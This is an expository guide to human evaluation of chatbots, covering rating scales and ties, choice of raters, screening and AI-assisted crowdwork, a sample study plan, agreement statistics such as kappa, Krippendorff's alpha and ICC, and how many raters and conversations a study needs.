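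Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, tested the scale without a reference. Ten people rated how positive each of 100 Amazon product reviews was, using seven labelled points, a slider, or a click on a blank line. The ICC was 0.74 for both the points and the slider, and 0.64 for the line. Average ratings on all three correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. The slider was the fastest. Asking separately how positive and how negative a review was took longer and, with labelled points, lowered the ICC to 0.60.

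Point scales and sliders were thus about equally good, and what people were rating mattered far more. When the same team had raters use the slider on replies in conversations, one rater's scores correlated at only about 0.3 with another's. This isn't the same statistic as the ICC, but the drop is large. A team would do better to work on defining "helpful" than on choosing between a five-point and a seven-point scale.

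Every point on the scale needs a label, so that raters don't each invent a meaning for 4. The midpoint is especially ambiguous, because people use a 3 out of 5 to mean that a reply was average, that it was good in one way and bad in another, or that they couldn't tell. An even number of points forces raters to lean one way. A separate "can't judge" box seems better, since it removes only the answers that carry no opinion.

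A tie in a comparison is the equivalent of the midpoint on a rating scale. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties made up 11.4% of votes for the median pair of chatbots on Arena, and 21.1% where the two were closely matched. Without a tie option, many of those voters would have had to guess. Discarding ties exaggerates the winner's lead. If 30 raters pick A, 20 pick B and 50 call a tie, A's share is 60% when ties are discarded, but 55% when each tie counts as half a win for both.

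Some teams also ask raters how strongly they prefer one reply. In *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere on its language model, raters first scored each reply from 1 to 5, then chose whether one was "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or whether they tied. Merging the strong and slight preferences left the ranking of models unchanged, but the finer choices helped raters feel confident in their answers.

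### What raters read, and whose conversation it is

Raters who see single replies can't notice when a chatbot gives the same advice three times in a row. Li and colleagues give this as their main reason for comparing whole conversations. However, the BlenderBot results showed that comparing reply by reply can be better at catching replies that make no sense in context.

*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) reports different results for single replies and whole conversations. Carebot, a chatbot built for young adults who look after someone, scored higher than its rival on single replies. Caregivers who had whole conversations rated Carebot no higher overall than its rival and more often found its replies too practical. The unit rated may not be the only cause of the difference, since the AI model that wrote Carebot's training data was also the main grader of the single replies.

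Having a chatbot talk to itself, known as self-chat, is a cheap way to get whole conversations. In the ACUTE-Eval experiments, six of seven chatbots ranked in the same order whether they had talked to people or to themselves. The seventh, from the company Hugging Face, placed fourth with people but lost to every other chatbot in self-chat, where its conversations quickly broke down. Self-chat is fine for testing early versions of a system, but it can fail badly for one chatbot even when the results for the others show no sign of a problem.

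When people talk to the chatbots themselves, a team must decide how much of their side to script. If everyone sends the same messages, the chatbots face identical tests, but the next message can't respond to a chatbot's question. Reply B to the sleepless job-seeker, which asks what worries them most, would look pointless if the next scripted message were about pillows. Free conversation avoids this, but one chatbot may get harder topics than another. A common compromise is to set the situation and let people choose their own words. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), people picked an emotion from a list of five, described a time they had felt it, and continued the conversation freely.

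That study also compared first-person and third-party ratings. Paid workers held 314 conversations of about ten exchanges with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and rated each from 1 to 5 on qualities including how much they liked it. Three outsiders then read 96 of the conversations and rated them as if they had been the user. The correlation between the user's liking and the outsiders' average was 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for conversations about a topic from Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.27 for ratings of empathy and 0.14 for ratings of how engaging the chatbot was.

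In one conversation, a user mentioned a big move in two weeks, and the chatbot replied, "That's exciting! How are you feeling about it?" The outside raters gave the conversation an average of 3.67 for liking, while the user gave it a 1.

Some of this gap is noise, because the outsiders hardly agreed with each other (every Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.25) and an average of three people who disagree can't track anyone's opinion closely. Using more outsiders per conversation would reduce this noise. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) also recommend this in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, after finding that people who rated transcripts for many separate qualities mostly gave one overall impression. More outsiders would not help if they lack information that only the user has, such as whether the move was exciting.

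Participants can best say whether they enjoyed a conversation, felt understood or would come back. Outside raters are better placed to judge whether the chatbot contradicted itself or got a fact wrong, because participants have other things to attend to during the conversation.

In either case, raters shouldn't know which system they are judging, but hiding its name isn't always enough. The forum study by Zhang and colleagues concealed authors, dates and votes, yet most students still identified the human answer in 93% of the pairs with unedited AI text. Raters who dislike AI writing, or who recognise a favourite chatbot's style, can let that affect their ratings without seeing a label.

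Order is easier to control. Side-by-side studies shuffle left and right for each pair, and a study in which people talk to two chatbots should vary which comes first, because the first one sets expectations for the second. Entering the same chatbot on both sides is a simple test of the whole setup. If one side clearly wins, something other than the chatbots is determining the result. Li and colleagues ran this test for three of their questions and got close to 50–50 each time.

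### Crowdworkers, students and developers

Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had four groups judge conversations from the ABC-Eval collection described earlier. The groups were 46 students who had held the conversations, 8 students who only read them, 32 crowdworkers with good records and 3 people who build chatbots. All four groups had the same instructions and judged eight qualities, using both 1-to-5 ratings and comparisons of two conversations.

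The groups agreed poorly on individual conversations. For overall quality, alpha between any two groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.51 with ratings and from 0.16 to 0.40 with comparisons. They agreed better on the differences between chatbots, which most evaluations are meant to measure, because averaging over many conversations cancels much of the disagreement about each one. Finch and colleagues measured the gap between each pair of chatbots in standard deviations and checked how much it changed from group to group. When they used ratings and left out the developers, the gap rarely changed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. They cite a similar result from Amazon's Alexa Prize, where average ratings of 15 chatbots by users and by Amazon employees had a correlation of 0.93.

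Comparisons were less stable across groups, so the researchers recommended ratings. Part of the instability probably comes from having less data. For instance, the students who chatted produced 400 rated conversations but only 200 comparisons.

The developers saw much larger differences between chatbots than the other groups did. On informativeness, the differences averaged 0.73 standard deviations for developers and 0.19 to 0.27 for the other groups. The developers may well notice things that other people miss. But there were only three of them, and they rated fewer than half of the conversations, so personal quirks and chance could have inflated the gaps. Either way, a team that wants to know what ordinary users will think shouldn't ask its own engineers.

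Experts are worth their cost when a layperson can't spot the mistake, as with the invented clinical trial about warm milk or the legal answers that practicing lawyers judged. Real users are the natural choice for rating satisfaction, provided they resemble the people who will use the product, since groups of users can differ in what they like. For free-form chat, raters who only read the conversations are hard to find. Finch and colleagues tried several times to recruit students for this role and ended up with eight, probably because chatting is more enjoyable.

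### Screening out careless raters

Paid raters have a reason to work fast, and some click without reading. Training like that of the ABC-Eval raters catches some of this carelessness. Many studies also add attention checks, which are questions that anyone paying attention could answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 pre-qualified workers answered three of these, and the researchers excluded only four people. Easy checks unrelated to the task mostly detect people who aren't looking at the screen, though these workers may have been careful. Numaya and colleagues limited their study to workers who scored well on a trial task, then put questions with verifiable answers into the rating form itself.

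Comparisons allow a more relevant check on raters, because researchers can include a pair with a known answer. In ACUTE-Eval, every rater first compared a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who preferred the chatbot. Someone clicking at random has a one in two chance of passing one such check, but only a one in eight chance of passing three.

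Planted pairs should be obvious enough that a wrong answer means carelessness. Excluding people because they disagree with others on the real items is riskier, since it can remove honest minority opinions and make agreement look better than it is. It also may not help, because when Han and colleagues dropped the 5% or 20% of workers who agreed least with the others, automatic scorers trained on the remaining ratings did not consistently improve.

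Limiting how much each person rates reduces the influence of careful raters whose judgments are unusual. Li and colleagues gave each worker only a few pairs of conversations, after early trials showed that limiting any one person's influence was important for reproducing results. They also showed each pair only once, so that no single memorable exchange could decide the outcome.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

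A rater can also paste both replies into a chatbot and ask which is better. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI for a summarising task. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated around 30%, and found that asking workers not to use AI and adding obstacles such as blocking copy and paste roughly halved its use. Writing a summary is tedious work that AI does well, so these figures are weak evidence of how often raters use it to pick the better of two replies.

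Much better evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). The study matched chat histories donated by 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with their records on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, rather than relying on workers' own reports or AI detectors. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1% involved help from ChatGPT, with no sign of an increase.

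Although 68% of the workers had used AI at least once, 21 people (5% of the workers) accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. AI use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, which is a concern for conversation studies. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's detector for AI-written text covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 with a recorded decision where the instructions had clearly banned AI.

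The true rate could be higher than 1% because the study didn't cover other AI services, which most of these workers also used, or lower because it included only regular ChatGPT users, who probably cheat more than average.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, found that 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for written answers had seen some that looked AI-generated. This does not contradict the previous finding, because at a rate of 1%, someone who collects 200 submissions should expect about two assisted ones, and written answers are where people notice them. The researchers mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast completion, neither of which proves AI use. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill it in.

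Software that completes studies with no person involved still seems rare. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an earlier benchmark found that 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of AI agents passed a video check. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers another study, which found few agents, and notes that two of the study's authors work for Prolific. Fraud by people may be the bigger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes apparent bots that turned out to be people abroad with little English, filling in surveys for money.

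AI help is a particular problem in chatbot evaluation because it can make the data look better. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed some of their 410 raters an AI model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. Those raters largely adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. They also felt more confident, but didn't work any faster. Raters who secretly consult the same chatbot would likewise agree with each other, and a researcher might mistake their agreement for reliability.

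Since a few people do most of it, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers' records across studies as well as checking each answer. Researchers can also ask about AI use at the end, after promising that the answer won't affect payment. A written reason, which ACUTE-Eval asked for in 2019, is now weaker evidence that a person made the choice, because a chatbot can write the reason too.

### A specification for one study

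Suppose a company has two versions of a general assistant, A and B, and wants to know which one people would rather use for everyday worries such as the night before a job interview. It also wants to know whether either version makes up facts. A complete plan could fit on one page:

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Main question | "Which assistant would you rather use again for a problem like these?" Options: A much more, A slightly more, no preference, B slightly more, B much more. The screen calls them "first" and "second". |
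| Rating after each conversation | "How much did this assistant help with your problem?" 1 = not at all, 2 = a little, 3 = somewhat, 4 = a lot, 5 = completely, plus a "can't judge" box. |
| Conversation | Each rater names two current worries and discusses one with each version, in their own words, for eight messages. |
| Order and blinding | Software randomly decides which version comes first and which worry it gets. Both use the same screen, with no names or logos. |
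| Raters | 220 adults who use a chatbot at least monthly, none of them employees. Each takes part once. The plan allows for losing 20. |
| Fact check | 12 trained readers mark each reply yes or no for "states a specific fact that a search contradicts or can't support". Two readers check each of the 400 conversations, and nobody reads more than 70. |
| Training for readers | Five practice conversations with corrections, then a sixth on which they must match at least 90% of the answer key. |
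| Screening | Two planted pairs in which one assistant keeps repeating itself, and one four-option question about what the rater has just discussed. Anyone who misses one is out. A random clicker has a 1 in 16 chance of passing. |
| AI use | The instructions ask raters not to use other AI tools, and the chat box blocks pasting. A final question asks whether they did, with payment guaranteed. The team reports results with and without those who say yes. |
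| Pilot | 40 other raters get version A twice. If 27 or more prefer the same position, first or second, the team looks for a fault before going on. |
| Main result | Win rate of B, with strong and slight preferences merged and "no preference" counted as half a win for each. With 200 raters, B needs about 57% to be clearly ahead. |
| Cost | 260 half-hour sessions at $18 an hour ($2,340), 800 readings of six minutes at $25 an hour ($2,000) and an hour's training for each reader ($300): $4,640 before platform fees. |

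## Measuring agreement and deciding how many raters are needed

The plan above has two readers check every conversation for invented facts, so the team can measure how far the readers agree. Several statistics measure agreement, and the same data can look very different depending on which one the team uses. Agreement also affects how many raters and conversations a study needs, but the relationship is not simple.

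### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the number of items on which two raters give the same answer, divided by the number of items. Suppose the two readers mark 100 replies yes or no for invented facts:

| | Reader 2: yes | Reader 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader 1: yes** | 6 | 6 |
| **Reader 1: no** | 4 | 84 |

The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 replies, but they would agree on many by chance because most replies contain no invented facts. Reader 1 marks yes on 12% of replies and Reader 2 on 10%. If they marked at random at these rates, both would mark yes on 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of replies and no on 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2%, so they would agree on 80.4%.

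Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Kappa suits two raters choosing among unordered categories.

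### When nearly every answer is the same

Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree, if one answer dominates. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether chatbots act on what they remember about a user only when it is appropriate. Each item pairs two situations. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has plenty of credit at a market in one situation, and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. Two people checked 200 pairs, judging among other things whether each pair made a properly controlled comparison. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0.

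The chance that both people accept a pair is 1.00 × 0.995 = 0.995, and the chance that both reject it is 0 × 0.005 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 99.5%, the same as their actual agreement, so the top of the fraction is zero.

This looks absurd, but there is a reason for it. With only one rejection in 400 marks, the data contain no evidence that the two people would reject the same pairs. Other questions in the same check gave equally odd results:

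| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Should the preference affect the answer here? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the comparison properly controlled? | 99.5% | 0 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 100% | undefined |

Only the first question received many of both answers. On the third, one person rejected three of 400 requests and the other rejected six, but they rejected none of the same requests. On the last, both people accepted every request, so the formula divides zero by zero.

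*Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating journals' policies, proposes a good remedy, which is to report agreement on yes and on no separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of items that both raters marked yes, divided by the total number of yes marks from both raters. For the third question, this gives 98.9% agreement on acceptance and 0% on rejection. For the two readers who looked for invented facts, it gives 55% on yes and 94% on no. These figures are more useful to the team than a kappa of 0.49 because they show that one reader often misses or disputes what the other finds.

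Some researchers instead use a corrected kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%, which would be 0.955 for the third question. I am wary of this correction because it gives a nearly perfect score even though the raters never agreed on the exceptions.

### Ties and near misses

Allowing ties lowers agreement because it gives raters more ways to differ. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) tested hotel and restaurant booking chatbots that adapted to a simulated user's personality. To check their automated judges, they had two people on Prolific compare each of 175 pairs of dialogues. Each rater chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same", which made up 22% of the answers.

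The two raters gave the same answer for 47.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.189. Leaving out every pair in which either rater called a tie, they agreed on 65.1%, with a kappa of 0.304. The published percentages fit only one breakdown of the 175 pairs:

- Same winner: 71
- Both called a tie: 12
- One called a tie and the other picked a winner: 54
- Opposite winners: 38

More than half of the disagreements were between a tie and a winner, and the raters chose opposite winners on about a fifth of pairs. Dropping ties raises agreement by nearly 18 points, but it also raises chance agreement from about 35% to about 50%, so kappa improves less than raw agreement does. It also removes 66 pairs, probably the closest ones, so the 65.1% describes only pairs in which both raters saw a winner.

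Weighted kappa keeps the ties and treats them as near misses. It suits two raters using ordered categories, including Likert ratings:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average distance between the two raters' answers / average distance expected by chance)

With linear weights, ratings of 4 and 5 are a distance of 1 apart, and ratings of 1 and 5 are 4 apart. Quadratic weights square these distances, giving 1 and 16. In the booking study, linear weights would make the distance between a tie and a win half the distance between opposite wins. If the raters' choices of winner split evenly between the two systems, linear weighted kappa is about 0.22, only slightly above the unweighted 0.189, because half credit for near misses raises the agreement expected by chance almost as much as the observed agreement.

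A paper that reports weighted kappa needs to state which weights it used. Quadratic weights tend to give higher values than linear ones, so *Automatic evaluation of degree of cleanliness in capsule endoscopy*, a medical imaging study, used linear weights.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Chatbot studies often have many raters, each of whom judges only some of the replies. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, handles any number of raters, missing ratings, and both categories and numbers:

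alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same reply. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the data set, whichever replies they belong to. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the two ratings match and 1 if they differ, and for numerical ratings it is usually the squared difference.

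Alpha doesn't escape the problem of a dominant answer. For the *PairPref* question with one rejection among 400 marks, alpha is also 0.

Careless labelling can also distort alpha. If software shuffles which reply appears first, two raters may prefer the same reply but one may record A and the other B. Researchers have to convert the letters back into replies before calculating alpha, or it will be near zero however well the raters agree.

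### Strict raters, lenient raters and the ICC

For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + unwanted variance)

The versions of the ICC differ in whether rater severity counts as unwanted. Suppose two raters score three replies:

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
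| Reply 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Reply 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The raters put the replies in the same order with the same gaps, but always differ by two points. The variance between replies is 1, the variance between raters is 2, and nothing is left over. The three standard formulas give completely different answers:

- The crossed ICC for consistency ignores severity: 1 / (1 + 0) = 1.
- The crossed ICC for absolute agreement counts severity as noise: 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33.
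- The one-way ICC takes no account of who gave which score, and comes out at 0.

The one-way formula doesn't use the raters' identities, so it treats the difference between the two scores for each reply as noise, with a variance of 2. Averages of two such scores would vary between replies with a variance of 1 even if all the replies were equally good. The averages in the table have a variance of exactly 1, so the estimated variance in quality is 0. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared differences, is 0 here for much the same reason.

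The one-way version is for studies in which different people rate each reply. The crossed versions need raters who judge the same replies, or at least overlapping sets. If the same raters score every chatbot, ranking the chatbots requires only consistency. Absolute agreement matters when a decision depends on the score itself, such as when a chatbot must average 4 before release.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the one-way, absolute-agreement and consistency forms of the coefficient. If the three values are nearly equal, differences in rater severity hardly matter. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the raters differ systematically and the one-way value is misleading, so a paper should report both the consistency and absolute-agreement values.

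| Measure | Suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any categories, alongside another measure | Looks high when one answer dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories without an order | Falls to zero when one answer dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered categories | Depends on the choice of weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps in the data | Counts severity as disagreement |
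| ICC | Numerical ratings | Means little unless the paper names the version |

Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, writes that in many studies researchers use the wrong statistic to measure reliability, report too little for readers to interpret it, or ignore how low reliability affects their later statistical tests.

### What averaging does to reliability

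One rater's score may be unreliable while the average of ten raters' scores is quite steady. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of a single rater:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

| Single-rater reliability | Average of 3 raters | Average of 9 raters | Raters needed for 0.75 |
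|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 27 |
| 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 2 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for the number of raters, which is 3 × (1 − *r*) / *r* for a target of 0.75. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by AI models, uses this formula to plan its human ratings. In an earlier collection of drawings, a single rating of creativity had a reliability of 0.39, for which the formula gives 0.84 with eight ratings. *PainterBench* also ran a pilot on 30 drawings and used a cautious bound on the result to calculate that it needed 12 ratings per drawing. The caution seems sensible, because 30 drawings give only a rough estimate of *r*.

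The formula assumes that the extra raters resemble the first ones, and it says nothing about validity.

### Nine raters, in text and in speech

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how the reliability of chatbot reply ratings grows with the number of raters, and whether people prefer the same replies when they hear them rather than read them. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, each with two candidate replies, and used software to turn the 200 replies into speech. They recruited 106 people on Prolific and kept 94 in the analysis. About half read the replies and the others listened. Each person judged about 20 exchanges, rating each reply on a slider from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect) and then choosing a winner or a tie.

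| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average raters per reply | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| ICC, one rater | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| ICC, average of all raters | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| Alpha, slider ratings | 0.228 | 0.315 |
| Alpha, choices with ties as near misses | 0.217 | 0.157 |
| Alpha, choices with all disagreements equal | 0.031 | 0.010 |

No difference between text and speech was statistically significant. The study attributes the near-zero alphas in the last row to the shuffled order of the replies, the labelling problem described above.

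The Spearman–Brown formula reproduces the study's reliability figures for averaged ratings. For text, it gives 9 × 0.241 / (1 + 8 × 0.241) = 0.74. This checks the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence for the formula, because the study calculated both the single-rating and averaged-rating figures from the same variance estimates.

In those estimates, the text ratings for a set of 30 exchanges had a variance of 59.4 from differences between replies, 170.9 from differences in rater severity and 470.2 from everything else. The single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is therefore 59.4 / 700.5 = 0.085. Removing the differences in severity would raise it only to 59.4 / 529.6 = 0.11, so most of the noise came from differences in taste and from chance.

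Ratings by the same people using the same slider had an ICC of 0.241 on all 100 exchanges and 0.085 on these 30. Reliability depends on the items as well as the raters, because replies of similar quality leave less variance to detect.

In the study, the average text and speech ratings favoured the same reply in only 53 of 100 exchanges. In one exchange where they disagreed, a user asked for an interesting fact about fish. Readers rated a reply with three facts 82 and a reply with one fact 48, while listeners rated them 58 and 91. One listener complained that the longer reply "went off course".

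Despite examples like this, much of the 53% may be noise. In a later analysis of 30 exchanges, the researchers repeatedly split the raters within one format into two random halves and compared the winners each half chose. The halves agreed only 54% of the time for text and 56% for speech. If readers barely agree with each other, their poor agreement with listeners says little about the effect of speech. Each half had only four or five raters, so full panels should agree somewhat more often.

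The ICC can still be 0.74 despite this because it is calculated across all 200 replies. Some exchanges had two good replies and others had two poor ones. When raters agree on which exchanges those are, the ICC rises, but that agreement doesn't show which reply in a pair is better. A team that wants to identify the better reply reliably should calculate the reliability of the difference between the two ratings.

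A statistical model of the individual ratings, which allows for noise, gives better evidence that speech matters. The average preference didn't shift between formats, but the effect of format varied significantly between exchanges, with a standard deviation of about 13 points on the 100-point scale. So listening probably changes some preferences, though the 53% is a poor measure of how many.

When people declared a winner, their ratings of the two replies differed by an average of 42 points in text and 28 in speech. Longer replies got higher ratings in both formats, especially in text. The second reply scored about 2.6 points higher than the first. Each exchange took 79 seconds in text and 136 in speech.

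### Published agreement rates and cut-offs

Published rates of rater agreement on preferences range from under 50% to over 75%. Two of the best-known figures are 73% to 77% for summaries in 2020 and about 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in 2022. Broukhim and colleagues list both and warn that such percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Material | Agreement | What the figure counts |
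|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 (historical) | 73–77% | Matching choices by individual raters |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 2022 (historical) | About 63% | Matching choices by individual raters |
| Alpaca replies (Bansal and colleagues, 2023) | 62.7% | One rater against the majority of three others, with half a point when only one side called a tie |
| Booking dialogues (Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, 2026) | 47.4% | Two raters giving the same one of three answers |
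| The same dialogues, ties left out | 65.1% | Two raters picking the same winner |

The agreement rate depends as much on whom a rater is compared with as on how ties are treated, even when all raters are equally good. Suppose every rater has an 80% chance of picking the more popular of two replies. Two raters then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). One rater agrees with the majority of three others on 74% of pairs, and with the majority of a very large panel on 80%.

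Agreement depends partly on whether it is measured per reply or per situation. In *PairPref*, the two people also marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable in each situation. They agreed on 87.7% of individual replies but on the complete set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations. Agreement is also higher when one reply in each pair is obviously bad.

Many papers try to get round this by labelling their kappa. The labels usually come from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which *Beyond "Doing Better"*, a study of rating scales for cats' well-being, sets out in full. On that scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch themselves called these divisions arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, so raters working with the same care and skill can get "slight" agreement on one question and "almost perfect"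 on another, as the people checking *PairPref* found.

Labels for ICC values also vary. Broukhim and colleagues use a scale on which "good" starts at 0.75, so their text average of 0.738 is just below it. *Clinical practice guidelines for the treatment of squamous cell carcinoma*, a review of cancer guidelines, uses a scale on which 0.60 to 0.74 is "good".

A more useful standard is whether the ratings are reliable enough for the decision they support. Raters who agree poorly on single items can still agree well enough to rank systems. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected professional translators' ratings of machine translation systems and compared the translators' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For translations into Chinese, two translators' rankings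 on a single document had an average tau of only 0.29. Rankings based on all the documents they shared had a tau of 0.85.

### Human agreement as a benchmark for automated judges

Researchers often justify using an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the booking study, two AI judges matched individual human raters 59.0% of the time on average, while human raters matched each other 47.4% of the time. Excluding ties, the figures were 76.3% and 65.1%. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable substitutes for human observers.

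Beating human agreement is easier than it sounds, because comparing two people involves two sets of random errors and comparing a person with a steady judge involves only one. If each rater picks the more popular dialogue 77.5% of the time, two raters agree on 65.1% of pairs. A judge that always picked the more popular dialogue would agree with each of them 77.5% of the time. The AI judges' 76.3% is close to that ceiling. This is impressive, but it doesn't mean that the judges understand satisfaction better than people do. (The comparison is approximate, because the two percentages cover slightly different sets of ratings.)

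Ties also explain some of the gap. One AI judge called a tie on 0.6% of pairs and the other on 7.4%, while humans did so in 22% of their ratings. An AI judge that almost never calls a tie will overstate how often people would notice a difference.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proposes a fairer way to compare an AI judge with human raters. Researchers set aside some human raters as the standard, then score both the AI judge and panels of other humans against it. The result is the number of human raters whose combined verdict is as good as the AI judge's. An AI judge might easily match one person but do worse than five people voting. The booking study couldn't run this test on larger panels because each pair had only two raters.

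AI ratings may also help decide which exchanges need more human raters. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed more when an AI model rated the two replies very differently. A single human rating matched the whole panel's winner 76% to 78% of the time for exchanges with the widest gaps between AI ratings, and about half the time for those with the narrowest. They suggest using two raters when the gap is wide and three otherwise, which requires a third fewer ratings for the wide-gap exchanges. But they measured accuracy against the choice of a panel of eight to ten people, and the split-half results suggest that a second panel would often choose differently. Two or three raters seem too few for close pairs.

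### How many conversations

The number of conversations a study needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level. When separate groups of people rate two chatbots, the formula is

conversations per chatbot = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

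The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 1 point on a Likert scale, detecting a difference of 0.4 points takes about 98 conversations per chatbot. Detecting 0.2 points takes about 392, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

For a win rate, the standard deviation of a single choice is about 0.5, and the comparison is with a fixed 50%:

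comparisons = (2.8 × 0.5 / difference from 50%)²

Telling 55% from 50% takes (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 784 comparisons.

Under these formulas, the plan at the end of the previous section looks less promising. With 200 raters, version B needs an observed win rate of about 57% to be clearly ahead. If its true win rate is 57%, the study will miss that threshold about half the time. The study reaches 80% power only if the true rate is about 60%.

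The ratings in the same plan can detect a smaller effect because each person rates both versions. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, then 200 people give 80% power to detect an average difference of 2.8 / √200 ≈ 0.2 points.

The 784 comparisons must also be independent. Suppose 49 people make 16 comparisons each. One person's choices tend to reflect the same tastes. If any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 784 comparisons carry as much information as 784 / (1 + 15 × 0.1) ≈ 314 independent ones.

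Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens when researchers ignore which ratings came from the same person. They simulated many studies by redrawing ratings from real data sets, sometimes keeping track of who gave each rating and sometimes treating every rating as if it came from a new person. In one data set, raters had judged social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. Keeping these batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures, and to 1,000 on others. The fivefold increase is approximate because the simulation tried only a few totals. For 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had judged, keeping track of raters weakened the evidence but mostly didn't change the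 number of ratings needed.

Ranking several systems reliably can take fewer raters than scoring them precisely. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, the order of seven systems closely matched the final ranking after about 100 raters, and the order of five systems did so after about 200, though the margins of error on the scores were still wide. The final ranking included those raters' judgments, so a ranking from new raters would probably match it less closely.

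### More raters or more items

A team with a budget for 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 conversations, or have ten people rate each of 100. The first option is usually better for ranking chatbots by average score.

With one rating per conversation, a study needs 98 conversations per chatbot to detect a 0.4-point difference. If the single-rater reliability is 0.24, about a quarter of the variance comes from real differences between conversations and the rest from raters. Averaging nine people's ratings of each conversation cuts the rater part to a ninth, so the total variance falls from 1 to 0.24 + 0.76 / 9 = 0.32. The study then needs only 32 conversations per chatbot, but the number of ratings per chatbot rises from 98 to 288.

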